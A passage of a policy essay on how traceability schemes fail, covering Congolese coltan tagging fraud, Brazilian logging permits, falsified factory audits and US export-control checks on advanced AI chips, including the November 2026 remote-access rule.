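The later steps are useful only if the agent in step 2 tagged the right ore. Global Witness checked this at Nzibira, a trading centre in South Kivu province, by comparing the logbooks with estimates of what the seven approved mines nearby could produce. In the first three months of 2021, officials tagged 82.9 tonnes of ore, but the mines produced only about 16.1 tonnes. Officials attributed 22.8 tonnes to the Chembeke mine, about 66 times its estimated output. Local sources said the extra ore came from unapproved mines, including one where a militia made miners work unpaid and charged traders about $5 per 50 kg.

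ITSCI and the Congolese agency that applies the mine tags disputed the estimates, which came from government and industry officials rather than measurements. Some error is likely, but the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of five to explain the whole gap. ITSCI also said that the official list of approved mines differed from the sites in its supply chain, but did not specify how.

Officials had a reason to tag doubtful ore. If they refused a bag, they expected a smuggler to take it to Rwanda and get it tagged there. According to Global Witness, ITSCI also benefits from high volumes, because levies on tagged minerals pay for most of its work. ITSCI denies any conflict of interest and says its field staff gain nothing from tagging more.

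ITSCI introduced boxes with three locks to control unused tags. The mining agency, the Ministry of Mines' local office and the miners' cooperative each hold one key. This control depends on the keyholders having different interests, but Global Witness found that officials and cooperatives alike favoured tagging as much ore as possible. ITSCI also limits the number of tags by estimating each mine's output. At three mines near Rubaya, its estimates for 2020 were more than ten times the UN's, which would have left many spare tags for ore from elsewhere. ITSCI said it had no reason to consider its figures inaccurate.

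### Rubaya ore with Rwandan tags

ITSCI stopped tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, after armed groups moved into the area. That made the ore ineligible for legal trade, but the mining continued. The UN Group of Experts (2025), which reports to the Security Council, found that smugglers took the ore to Rwanda, where exporters mixed it with local production. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) describes the experts' earlier finding that this was the region's largest contamination of mineral supplies on record. The experts estimated that 195 tonnes crossed the border in the last week of March 2025 alone, based on assumed loads for nine trucks and three smaller vehicles.

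M23 also looted more than 500 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from exporters' warehouses, and videos show its fighters removing the tags. ITSCI immediately cancelled the tag numbers. This would have exposed anyone who tried to sell a bag under its old number, but the looters no longer needed the numbers because they could take the ore to Rwanda and mix it with ore of legal origin.

Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) describes how smuggled ore gets new tags. Four traders said that the Rubaya ore they sold to ITSCI members received ITSCI tags. Only officials are allowed to apply these tags, but one trader said the exporter in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, put them on. Another said that Rwandan mining officials would bring as many tags as needed after a phone call, and a third said they collected tags at the border.

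This testimony comes from smugglers describing their own trade, but the export figures support it. Rwanda's coltan exports grew more than 2.5 times between 2021 and 2025. A Rwandan government agency says the country produces 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore a year, enough to make its exports plausible. The UN experts found that Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records contradicted this claim. Rwanda has denied inflating its production, but it doesn't publish figures for individual mines, which an expert could check by visiting them.

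### ITSCI's reply and the position in 2026

ITSCI argues that critics wrongly blame it for ore it never handled. ITSCI (2026) reports that the Rwandan tin, tantalum and tungsten ore it recorded fell by 11% in 2025, to 6,646 tonnes, while Rwanda's official exports rose by 33%, to 13,295 tonnes. ITSCI therefore covered about half of the total.

ITSCI's share of tantalum was considerably higher, and most of Rwanda's tantalum ore still left the country under ITSCI tags in 2025. The tonnage ITSCI recorded fell by 13%, or 316 tonnes, while official exports rose by 9%, or 212 tonnes. These changes imply that ITSCI recorded about 2,100 of roughly 2,600 tonnes that year, or four-fifths. The share would be nearer two-thirds if measured against the imports other countries reported, which exceeded Rwanda's reported exports.

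ITSCI acknowledges a high risk of smuggling and has suspended six exporters, but a suspended exporter can use another scheme. The exporter Space Mining began working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, in March 2025, seven months before its ITSCI suspension. Two traders told Global Witness that they had sold Rubaya ore to Space Mining that year. Better Mining, which does not publish its members' names, denies tagging conflict ore and says Global Witness has not provided evidence that any entered its system. Some companies have started their own schemes, which probably have even less outside supervision.

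M23 has gained more mines. It captured Nzibira in September 2025, and by late that year the territory it controlled produced about half of South Kivu's coltan, according to the UN Group of Experts.

### What a smelter audit can see

Smelters are a natural place to check origin because there are few of them, and nobody can trace the metal back to a mine after smelting. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry programme, audits how smelters check their suppliers. All eight passed these audits in 2024 and 2025, although Global Witness found evidence that at least four had probably processed ore from Rubaya.

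An RMI auditor reviews the smelter's trading links and its assessment of whether a mine could have produced the ore, but usually doesn't know how much the same mine sold to other smelters. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and exporters name it as the source of 8 tonnes sold that month to each of four smelters. Each auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes, and nobody compares the total of 32 with the mine's capacity. A shared record of sales by mine would expose the problem.

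RMI rejects the claim that its audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free. It points out that ore can spend more than a year in a warehouse, so a shipment from 2024 might fall under a later audit. That delay could explain why some smelters passed, but it wouldn't help an auditor see what the other smelters bought.

Companies further along the chain rely on these results. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about one of the four smelters, citing the smelter's RMI audit. In 2025 the EU recognised RMI's audit programme, so importers can use it to show they have met their legal duties. Amnesty International has challenged the EU over the traceability of its minerals, as mediacongo.net reports in *De Rubaya à Bruxelles, la filière opaque du coltan étiqueté « Rwanda »*.

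### Conflict-mineral disclosures in the United States

A 2010 US law led to a rule requiring companies to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. A company must first make a "reasonable" inquiry into the minerals' country of origin and, in some circumstances, then investigate their source and chain of custody.

*Conflict Minerals*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that 63% of the companies that filed in 2023 reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. More than a decade after the law passed, 62% of those that went on to investigate said they could not determine the source.

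The SEC does little to make companies find out where their minerals come from. In April 2017 its staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the second stage, and Mondaq's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026* reports no notable change since. People in the industry told GAO that some companies may file incomplete reports, or none, because they don't expect any penalty.

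The reports have still helped outside investigators, because many name smelters. Global Witness compared these names with trade records and found that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon reported smelters that it had linked to Rubaya ore. Smelters buy from many mines, so this doesn't show that any particular server contains tantalum from Rubaya. The method also depends on companies to keep publishing the names, and Apple stopped doing so in its SEC report in 2024.

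### Brazilian timber: permits for trees that did not exist

Brazil's logging permits record how much wood companies may legally cut and transport. The amount depends on an inventory of the trees on each property, so a company can gain by exaggerating the inventory. Suppose a property has 100 cubic metres of ipê, a valuable hardwood, but the inventory lists 300. The company can cut the real 100 and use the rest of the permit to sell 200 cubic metres that it cut illegally elsewhere. An official who stops the truck will find a valid permit, and an automated check of total sales will show that they are within the limit.

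*Fake legal logging in the Brazilian Amazon* (Brancalion, de Almeida and colleagues, 2018) compared logging permits with timber estimates from the national forest inventory, whose surveyors had no stake in the permits, to detect listed trees that did not exist. One high figure proves little, because some properties do have more ipê than average, but natural variation should put some permits above the estimate and others below it. The permits consistently overstated the most valuable species, and field checks confirmed fraud. Mongabay's *Fake logging permits undermine Amazonian conservation, say experts* (2018) reports the researchers' conclusion that someone had added trees deliberately so that the permits would cover illegal timber.

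The comparison can direct inspectors to suspicious properties without a count of every tree in the Amazon, but it will miss a company that adds only a few trees to each inventory. Missing such fraud may have serious consequences for ipê, which loggers may be overexploiting, according to Oregon State University's *Logging permit fraud threatens timber species Brazilian Amazon*.

### Falsified factory records

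Clothing brands commonly pay for or require audits to check whether suppliers obey labour laws. Auditors read time sheets and payroll records, which the factory can prepare for the visit. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working* describes Cornell University research which found that more than half of 31,652 audits in China and India over seven years relied on false or unreliable information.

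The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless record-keeping should produce errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that many factories were hiding violations.

A 2021 study by Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell found that 45% of more than 40,000 audits in 12 countries involved forged or unreliable records, according to AsiaGlobal Online. The study covered more countries than the earlier one, so its lower figure isn't evidence of improvement. Both figures include records that were unreliable but not forged, which makes them too high as estimates of fraud. But they also miss undetected forgeries, because those audits would be counted as reliable.

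Auditors who suspect a forgery have little power to investigate, and the factory often pays them, an arrangement that also produced false reports in the Gujarat experiment. In *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025), the American campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights values the audit industry at more than $300 million and warns that new laws, including the EU's supply-chain rules, could make companies rely on it even more.

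### A genuine record on the wrong goods

ITSCI tags, logging permits and audit reports can be genuine documents from the proper issuer and still record false information, because someone lied to the issuer about which mine the minerals came from, how many trees are standing or how long people worked. Comparing a tag with its logbook, or a truckload with its permit, won't reveal the lie because the two will match. The serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case allegedly worked the same way.

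The first entry in a traceability record is the hardest to supervise, because it is often made somewhere remote and the people present usually want the sale to go ahead. A scheme therefore needs some evidence that they don't control. Estimates of what a mine or forest could produce exposed false records in Congo and Brazil, much as a building's electricity supply can expose a false claim about its servers.

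### Physical tests, choke points and buyers who refuse

Coltan's chemical composition varies between deposits, so it gives some evidence of where the ore was mined. Germany spent millions of dollars developing a test, called the analytical fingerprint, that uses this composition to check a declared source. Global Witness says experts broadly accept the test as precise. But Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it, questioning its reliability, so nobody has used it for its intended purpose. Its success rate against smugglers is therefore unknown. Mixing ore from several mines would presumably make the results harder to interpret.

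Laboratories usually measure the tantalum content of coltan before export, which provides a cheaper clue to its origin than a fingerprint test. Global Witness saw one result above 41%, while Rwandan coltan typically has a much lower grade. The laboratory declined to comment. A high grade doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives a smelter a good reason to ask for a fingerprint test before it pays. No comparable test can show where an AI server has been, so proposals for chip registries rely on signed replies from the chip.

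Such a demand is practical because there are only eight major smelters, so an exporter would have few other places to sell. Taniobis, the smelter in Thailand, says it went further and stopped buying coltan from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023. This avoids the need to check each bag, but honest miners also lose a customer, which is why ITSCI warns against a general embargo.

If one buyer refuses ore, the seller may just find another. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned East Rise, a Hong Kong trading company, over conflict minerals. Tawotin, a Rwandan exporter that had supplied East Rise, then sold to a different trader. Tawotin denies that it sourced conflict ore in recent years.

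The clothing trade provides better evidence about refusal. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) studied more than a thousand factories that supplied Gap between 2010 and 2019. It compared factories just above and just below the cut-offs for Gap's compliance ratings, which should otherwise have been similar. While Gap took a mainly cooperative approach, a failing rating had no detectable effect on later compliance. Once Gap added the threat of penalties, factories that failed improved. Some of that improvement may not have been real, since a factory that could lose orders also has more reason to falsify its time sheets.

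## Government end-use checks and licences in operation

A company that fails an American end-use check can lose legal access to American chips from every seller. As long as BIS makes the checks and acts on what it finds, this is a much stronger threat than the possible loss of one customer, which is what a clothing factory faces if it fails Gap's rating.

### How a check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check, according to Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a report by the Commerce Department's inspector general. A pre-licence check takes place before BIS approves an export, and looks at whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. A post-shipment verification looks at whether the goods are where the buyer promised. The steps are much the same for both:

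1. BIS chooses a buyer or shipment, using licence applications, export filings and tips.
2. It asks the host government to agree, because American officials have no police powers abroad. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visit and sends its own officials along.
3. An American official, often an export control officer posted to an embassy, visits the premises, questions staff and asks to see the goods.
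4. BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the official could not establish who the buyer was or what had happened to the goods.

BIS may put a buyer it can't verify on the Unverified List. Sellers then can't use licence exceptions to supply that buyer, and for goods that need no licence they must first get a signed statement of end use. This is a mild penalty, since a dishonest buyer only has to sign another statement. The Entity List is much harsher. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed company, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse one, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

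Until October 2022, a host government could block an end-use check indefinitely by not answering. BIS then set a deadline. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on the Unverified List, and after 60 more days it can move the buyer to the Entity List. The deadline seems to have had some effect in China, where many checks had stalled. In August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

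Asking permission for a visit warns the company, though, and even a day's notice gives it time to prepare, as the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Avoiding the visit altogether is riskier. In October 2024, BIS added 26 companies and people to the Entity List, some of them for evading end-use checks, Export Compliance Daily reported.

### Eleven officers and 1,400 checks

BIS has few people to do this work. A House bill would post at least 20 export control officers abroad, because there were only 11 in 2025 and many countries had none (Congress.wiki, 2025). According to the bill's findings, also on Congress.wiki, BIS carried out over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024 and processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024. The figures below come from GAO, the congressional auditor; Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses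 With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025); and BIS's budget request (2025).

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | Over 1,400 | Fiscal 2024 |
| Export control officers abroad | 11 | 2025 |
| Licence applications processed | Over 45,000 | 2024 |
| Funded positions at BIS | 585 (up from 403 in 2013) | Fiscal 2024 |
| Of these, in export enforcement | 247 | Fiscal 2024 |
| Request for defence-related work, including end-use checks | $239 million (about double 2024) | Fiscal 2026 |
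| New export control officers requested | 18 | Fiscal 2026 |

If the 11 officers made all the checks, each would have made about 127 in the year, or more than two a week, often in several countries. In practice they share the work with other government personnel. GAO, in a report on firearms exports, lists several kinds of personnel who carry out checks for BIS, with different experience and limitations. Officials whose experience is with firearms may not be able to tell a dummy server from a real one.

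The US government checks few exports after shipment, even to the destination that concerns it most. Post-shipment verifications cover less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong, according to Commerce OIG (2026). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found a shortage of checks in countries that ship semiconductors on to Russia, and blamed Congress for not giving BIS enough money.

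A low rate would matter less if BIS chose its targets well and followed up on every failure. In a separate audit in May, Commerce OIG (2026) found problems at almost every stage. BIS had not documented its process or written detailed procedures for the checks. Evidence from some inspections never went to supervisors for review. Staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable rating or complete enforcement action after an unverified one. Commerce OIG also criticised how BIS picked high-risk shipments. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations.

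These weaknesses compound each other. Suppose checks reach 1% of shipments, expose half of the diversions among them, and lead to action in half of those cases. A diverted shipment then has a 1 in 400 chance of leading to action against the diverter. Good targeting could raise that chance many times over, so the criticism of BIS's selection methods is as serious as the shortage of officers.

BIS should at least know how often its checks have unfavourable results, but that rate is hard to interpret when officials pick the cases. The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials choose cases that already look doubtful, so this share can't be applied to American arms exports as a whole.

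### Megaspeed

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed has been through more of these government procedures than any other publicly known AI chip buyer. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, according to MeriTalk's account of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Business Today adds that Commerce's monitoring systems had detected signs of possible diversion. American officials reportedly visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia that year.

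In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Nvidia later stated that visits to Megaspeed's sites had found nothing wrong. That may be true, but it is weak evidence against diversion, since Megaspeed had reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued there. An inspector who sees only the servers on site can honestly report no sign of diversion, because the missing ones are elsewhere. To notice the shortfall, Nvidia would have needed a complete list of deliveries, which it would have had to assemble from many sellers.

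The "no sell" listing had a similar weakness. A private block list binds only the company that keeps it, so other sellers may keep supplying the buyer, as the later shipments to Megaspeed suggest. An Entity List designation would have required every seller to get a licence. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the government wanted to list Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in November 2026 that Commerce had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings.

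The delay may have been meant to avoid alerting the suspect. An export agency wants to stop the next delivery, but a public listing warns the suspect as well as the sellers, and prosecutors often prefer a suspect not to know what they have found. The delay still left sellers without official guidance for more than a year.

The joint statement the departments posted on 17 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed or its chief executive, and the company denies diversion. The public still doesn't know how BIS rated the June 2025 check. Even a perfect count would not have shown who was using the hardware, because Megaspeed's business was renting out computing time, and until November 2026 renting it to Chinese companies was widely thought legal.

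### Validated data centres

A licence lets BIS set conditions before the chips leave, when it has the most power over the buyer. BIS used this power in October 2024, when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a status for approved data centres. BIS would examine a data centre once, and sellers could then supply it without a separate licence for each order. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

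The AI Diffusion Framework would have added stricter conditions for companies with approval to operate in many countries. They would have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another, and some could have kept no more than 25% of their AI computing power in certain places. The notice would have helped verification because an inspector could have compared each planned move with what arrived.

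The November 2026 rule abolished the status and the rest of the framework, including the inventories and twice-yearly reports that approved data centres had to provide. BIS still approves some buyers by name. In July 2026 it cleared the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the Emirates otherwise need one.

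Approval in advance suits large operators with a fixed site and a lot to lose, but is less suitable for a start-up in a rented data hall. It also depends on later visits, because an honest applicant may change owners or run short of money.

### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review, for that chip and others below set levels of speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

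- Total sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the computing power it has sold in the United States.
- The sales may not delay any American customer's order.
- The buyer must have know-your-customer procedures that keep military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
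- A buyer that rents out computing must not pass on models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chips' performance.

The laboratory test is the easiest condition to trust because the laboratory handles the chips itself, chooses its own sample, and may have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter chooses and pays its own tester, as polluting factories in Gujarat did under the old rules, and BIS has not specified any back-checks. But an H200 is a standard product that anyone can test again, and BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time.

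That test shows what kind of chip is leaving the United States, but the evidence of who will use it comes mostly from the buyer, which describes its own screening procedures and names its remote users. BIS undertakes to confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but a visit to a data centre in China needs the Chinese government's consent. If that government wanted the chips for a military laboratory, it could stage the visit to hide this.

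Under the new policy, a company in Shanghai can apply for H200s, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. This gives Chinese companies less reason to hide purchases behind foreign subsidiaries, but the approved chips go to China, where American officials find it hardest to check them.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, changed two things that had made diversion through Southeast Asia easy.

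First, it requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Under the earlier rules, a false end user in Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok only had to satisfy the seller. The seller must now submit the transaction to BIS, which can compare it with other applications and with intelligence that no company has. As alleged, the Super Micro sales to Thailand and the Los Angeles sales to Malaysia and Singapore would both have needed a licence.

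Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt. The seller has to report each exempt sale by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. Serial numbers are not on the list, so BIS could learn that a company had received 500 chips in Johor but not whether a particular chip in Shenzhen was one of them.

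The exemption is also generous given that the alleged fronts prosecuted in Tampa and Los Angeles were American companies, as was the one in Houston. A new shell company in Florida could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Malaysia. The monthly report would create a record, but BIS would receive it after the chips had gone.

The other main change concerns remote access. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations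 a second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA gives the rounder figure of 750. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 42 eight-chip servers are enough.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work over a network. A Chinese company could therefore try to rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers, giving it 14,000 chips without any provider exceeding the limit. It could not easily train one very large model on chips spread this way, but it could run finished models for its customers or train many small ones. Each provider would see only its own share, much as each smelter auditor saw only one buyer's purchases from a mine.

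The control also applies after a chip is delivered. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer two years after delivery, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Operators that were already above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. There is an exception for computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media platform, but the operator has to file a claim for it with BIS. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so an official would need detailed records of the work to tell which they were doing.

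### What a seller now has to ask

The November rule partly reverses the old incentive not to ask questions. To show that it had no "knowledge" of a forbidden use, a chip seller must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks. These checks should cover whether Chinese or other restricted owners control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide the records, the seller must resolve that red flag before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the law will otherwise presume the seller knew.

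Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre customer that trains a model and then supplies it to a restricted company. For example, a Singaporean start-up might rent 2,000 H100s and train a model for a client in Beijing. The start-up could have only Singaporean owners and pay its bills on time, so the chip seller would need to know about the contract with the client, to which neither the seller nor the data centre is a party.

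Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) doubts that existing contracts give suppliers enough information about their customers' customers. Suppliers can write better terms into new contracts, but a customer that lies about its owners may also lie about its own customers. The rule gives good protection to a supplier that asks and receives a plausible false answer.

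### Auditing rented computing

An auditor can do better than read a customer list, because a data centre has only so many chip-hours to sell. Take a site with 8,000 H100s. In a 30-day month it can provide

8,000 × 24 × 30 = 5.76 million chip-hours

Suppose the operator's bills account for 4.6 million chip-hours and its maintenance records for another 400,000. The remaining 760,000 unexplained chip-hours are equivalent to about 1,050 chips running all month, which is above the licensing limit. The operator may say the chips were idle. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so the auditor could check this claim against the power company's bill.

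The next step is to find out who paid. An auditor might pick the ten largest accounts and a random sample of smaller ones, look up each customer's ultimate parent, and ask for proof of where the money came from. A customer with six employees and a $40 million computing bill should have clients of its own, and the auditor can ask to see those contracts.

An operator could still evade end-use checks by keeping a second set of books, and a Chinese company could do so by paying through a respectable reseller with hundreds of genuine customers. Usage logs help detect the reseller scheme, since a single training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while hundreds of small customers produce a more irregular pattern. But the operator holds the logs, and many customers would object to an outsider reading them.

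The rule also does not provide for an independent auditor. The company that wants to sell the chips asks for the records itself, as in the Super Micro case. BIS could correct this by making an outside audit a condition of a licence, as Aarne and Grunewald proposed for hardware, and by choosing the auditor itself.

### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

American rules apply to chips abroad, but local authorities control the airports and can inspect premises. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips. Anyone who takes servers containing these chips out of the country without a permit breaks Malaysian law, even if American officials can't prove a breach of their own rules. Malaysian authorities made a seizure at an airport in June 2026, which shows that they have enforced the law but not how many shipments get through.

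In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This could be more valuable than the permit, because each figure can be used to check the other, provided the power figures come from the electricity company.

Singapore has moved more cautiously, in keeping with its policy of not enforcing other countries' unilateral controls. In April 2025 it warned companies against using the country to get around such controls (WorldECR, 2025). It has also offered to facilitate American checks, which led to the joint visit to Megaspeed. Singapore can help in this way without adopting American law. Police presence also makes it harder for a company to refuse entry and gives Singapore evidence for its own fraud cases.

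The November rule gives host states a reason to help. According to Asianet Newsable, when BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American system. Such threats can produce real cooperation or just more paperwork. They are also in tension with Singapore's complaint that the United States had not supplied all the information Singapore requested.

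### Objections to licensing

Delay is the most practical objection. Staff turnover at BIS reached nearly 20% and the number of licences it processed fell by about a quarter, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. Billions of dollars' worth of exports were waiting. The November rule adds applications from five busy markets. An honest data centre operator in Johor may lose a customer while waiting for a licence, and an overworked official may approve a bad application because the file looks complete.

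The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and a company that challenges the rule in court will no doubt cite that advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. Congress has not passed that bill.

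BIS has made the problem worse by taking the position that renting to Chinese companies was already a violation in 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims "contestable". The claims may discourage cooperation, because an operator that applies for a licence by February has to describe its existing Chinese customers to an agency that regards the earlier business as illegal.

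The sale of restricted chips has serious military stakes. FDD (2026), a policy brief by an American think tank, cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces sought advanced Nvidia chips before and after the controls began, for units that develop nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks. The earlier system relied on sellers to stop such purchases, and the indictments allege that some of the sellers' own people helped the buyers. Under a licence requirement, an official who earns nothing from the sale reviews it before the goods ship.

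That seems to me a good enough reason to license large orders in the main diversion countries.

The case is weaker for small ones, where a few days of an official's time may cost more than the check is worth. A licensing system without enough staff could also add only paperwork, so funding for officers matters about as much as the rule's wording.

### Evidence of effect

The government mostly cites its own enforcement activity. By November 2026 it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, and Commerce said export-control penalties had risen to 18 times their level under the previous administration. More cases could mean better enforcement, more smuggling or both.

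The largest penalties have also fallen on established companies that can pay them. In June 2026 the German engineering group Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to pay BIS about $36 million over $72 million of shipments to Huawei. Such penalties give other large companies a reason to improve their checks but hardly affect shell companies.

The rise in the mark-up on smuggled servers in China offers some indirect evidence, although demand for the newest chips was also rising. The November rule is too recent to have affected prices or rentals.

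BIS could directly estimate how often shipments are diverted by using some of its checks on randomly chosen shipments. If it made 200 such checks, about a seventh of its yearly total, and ten failed, it could estimate that between roughly 2% and 9% of shipments had been diverted, provided that inspectors could tell real servers from dummies. Repeating this each year would show whether the rate was falling. A law of August 2025 already requires BIS to report to Congress annually on its end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), and BIS could include the results in that report.
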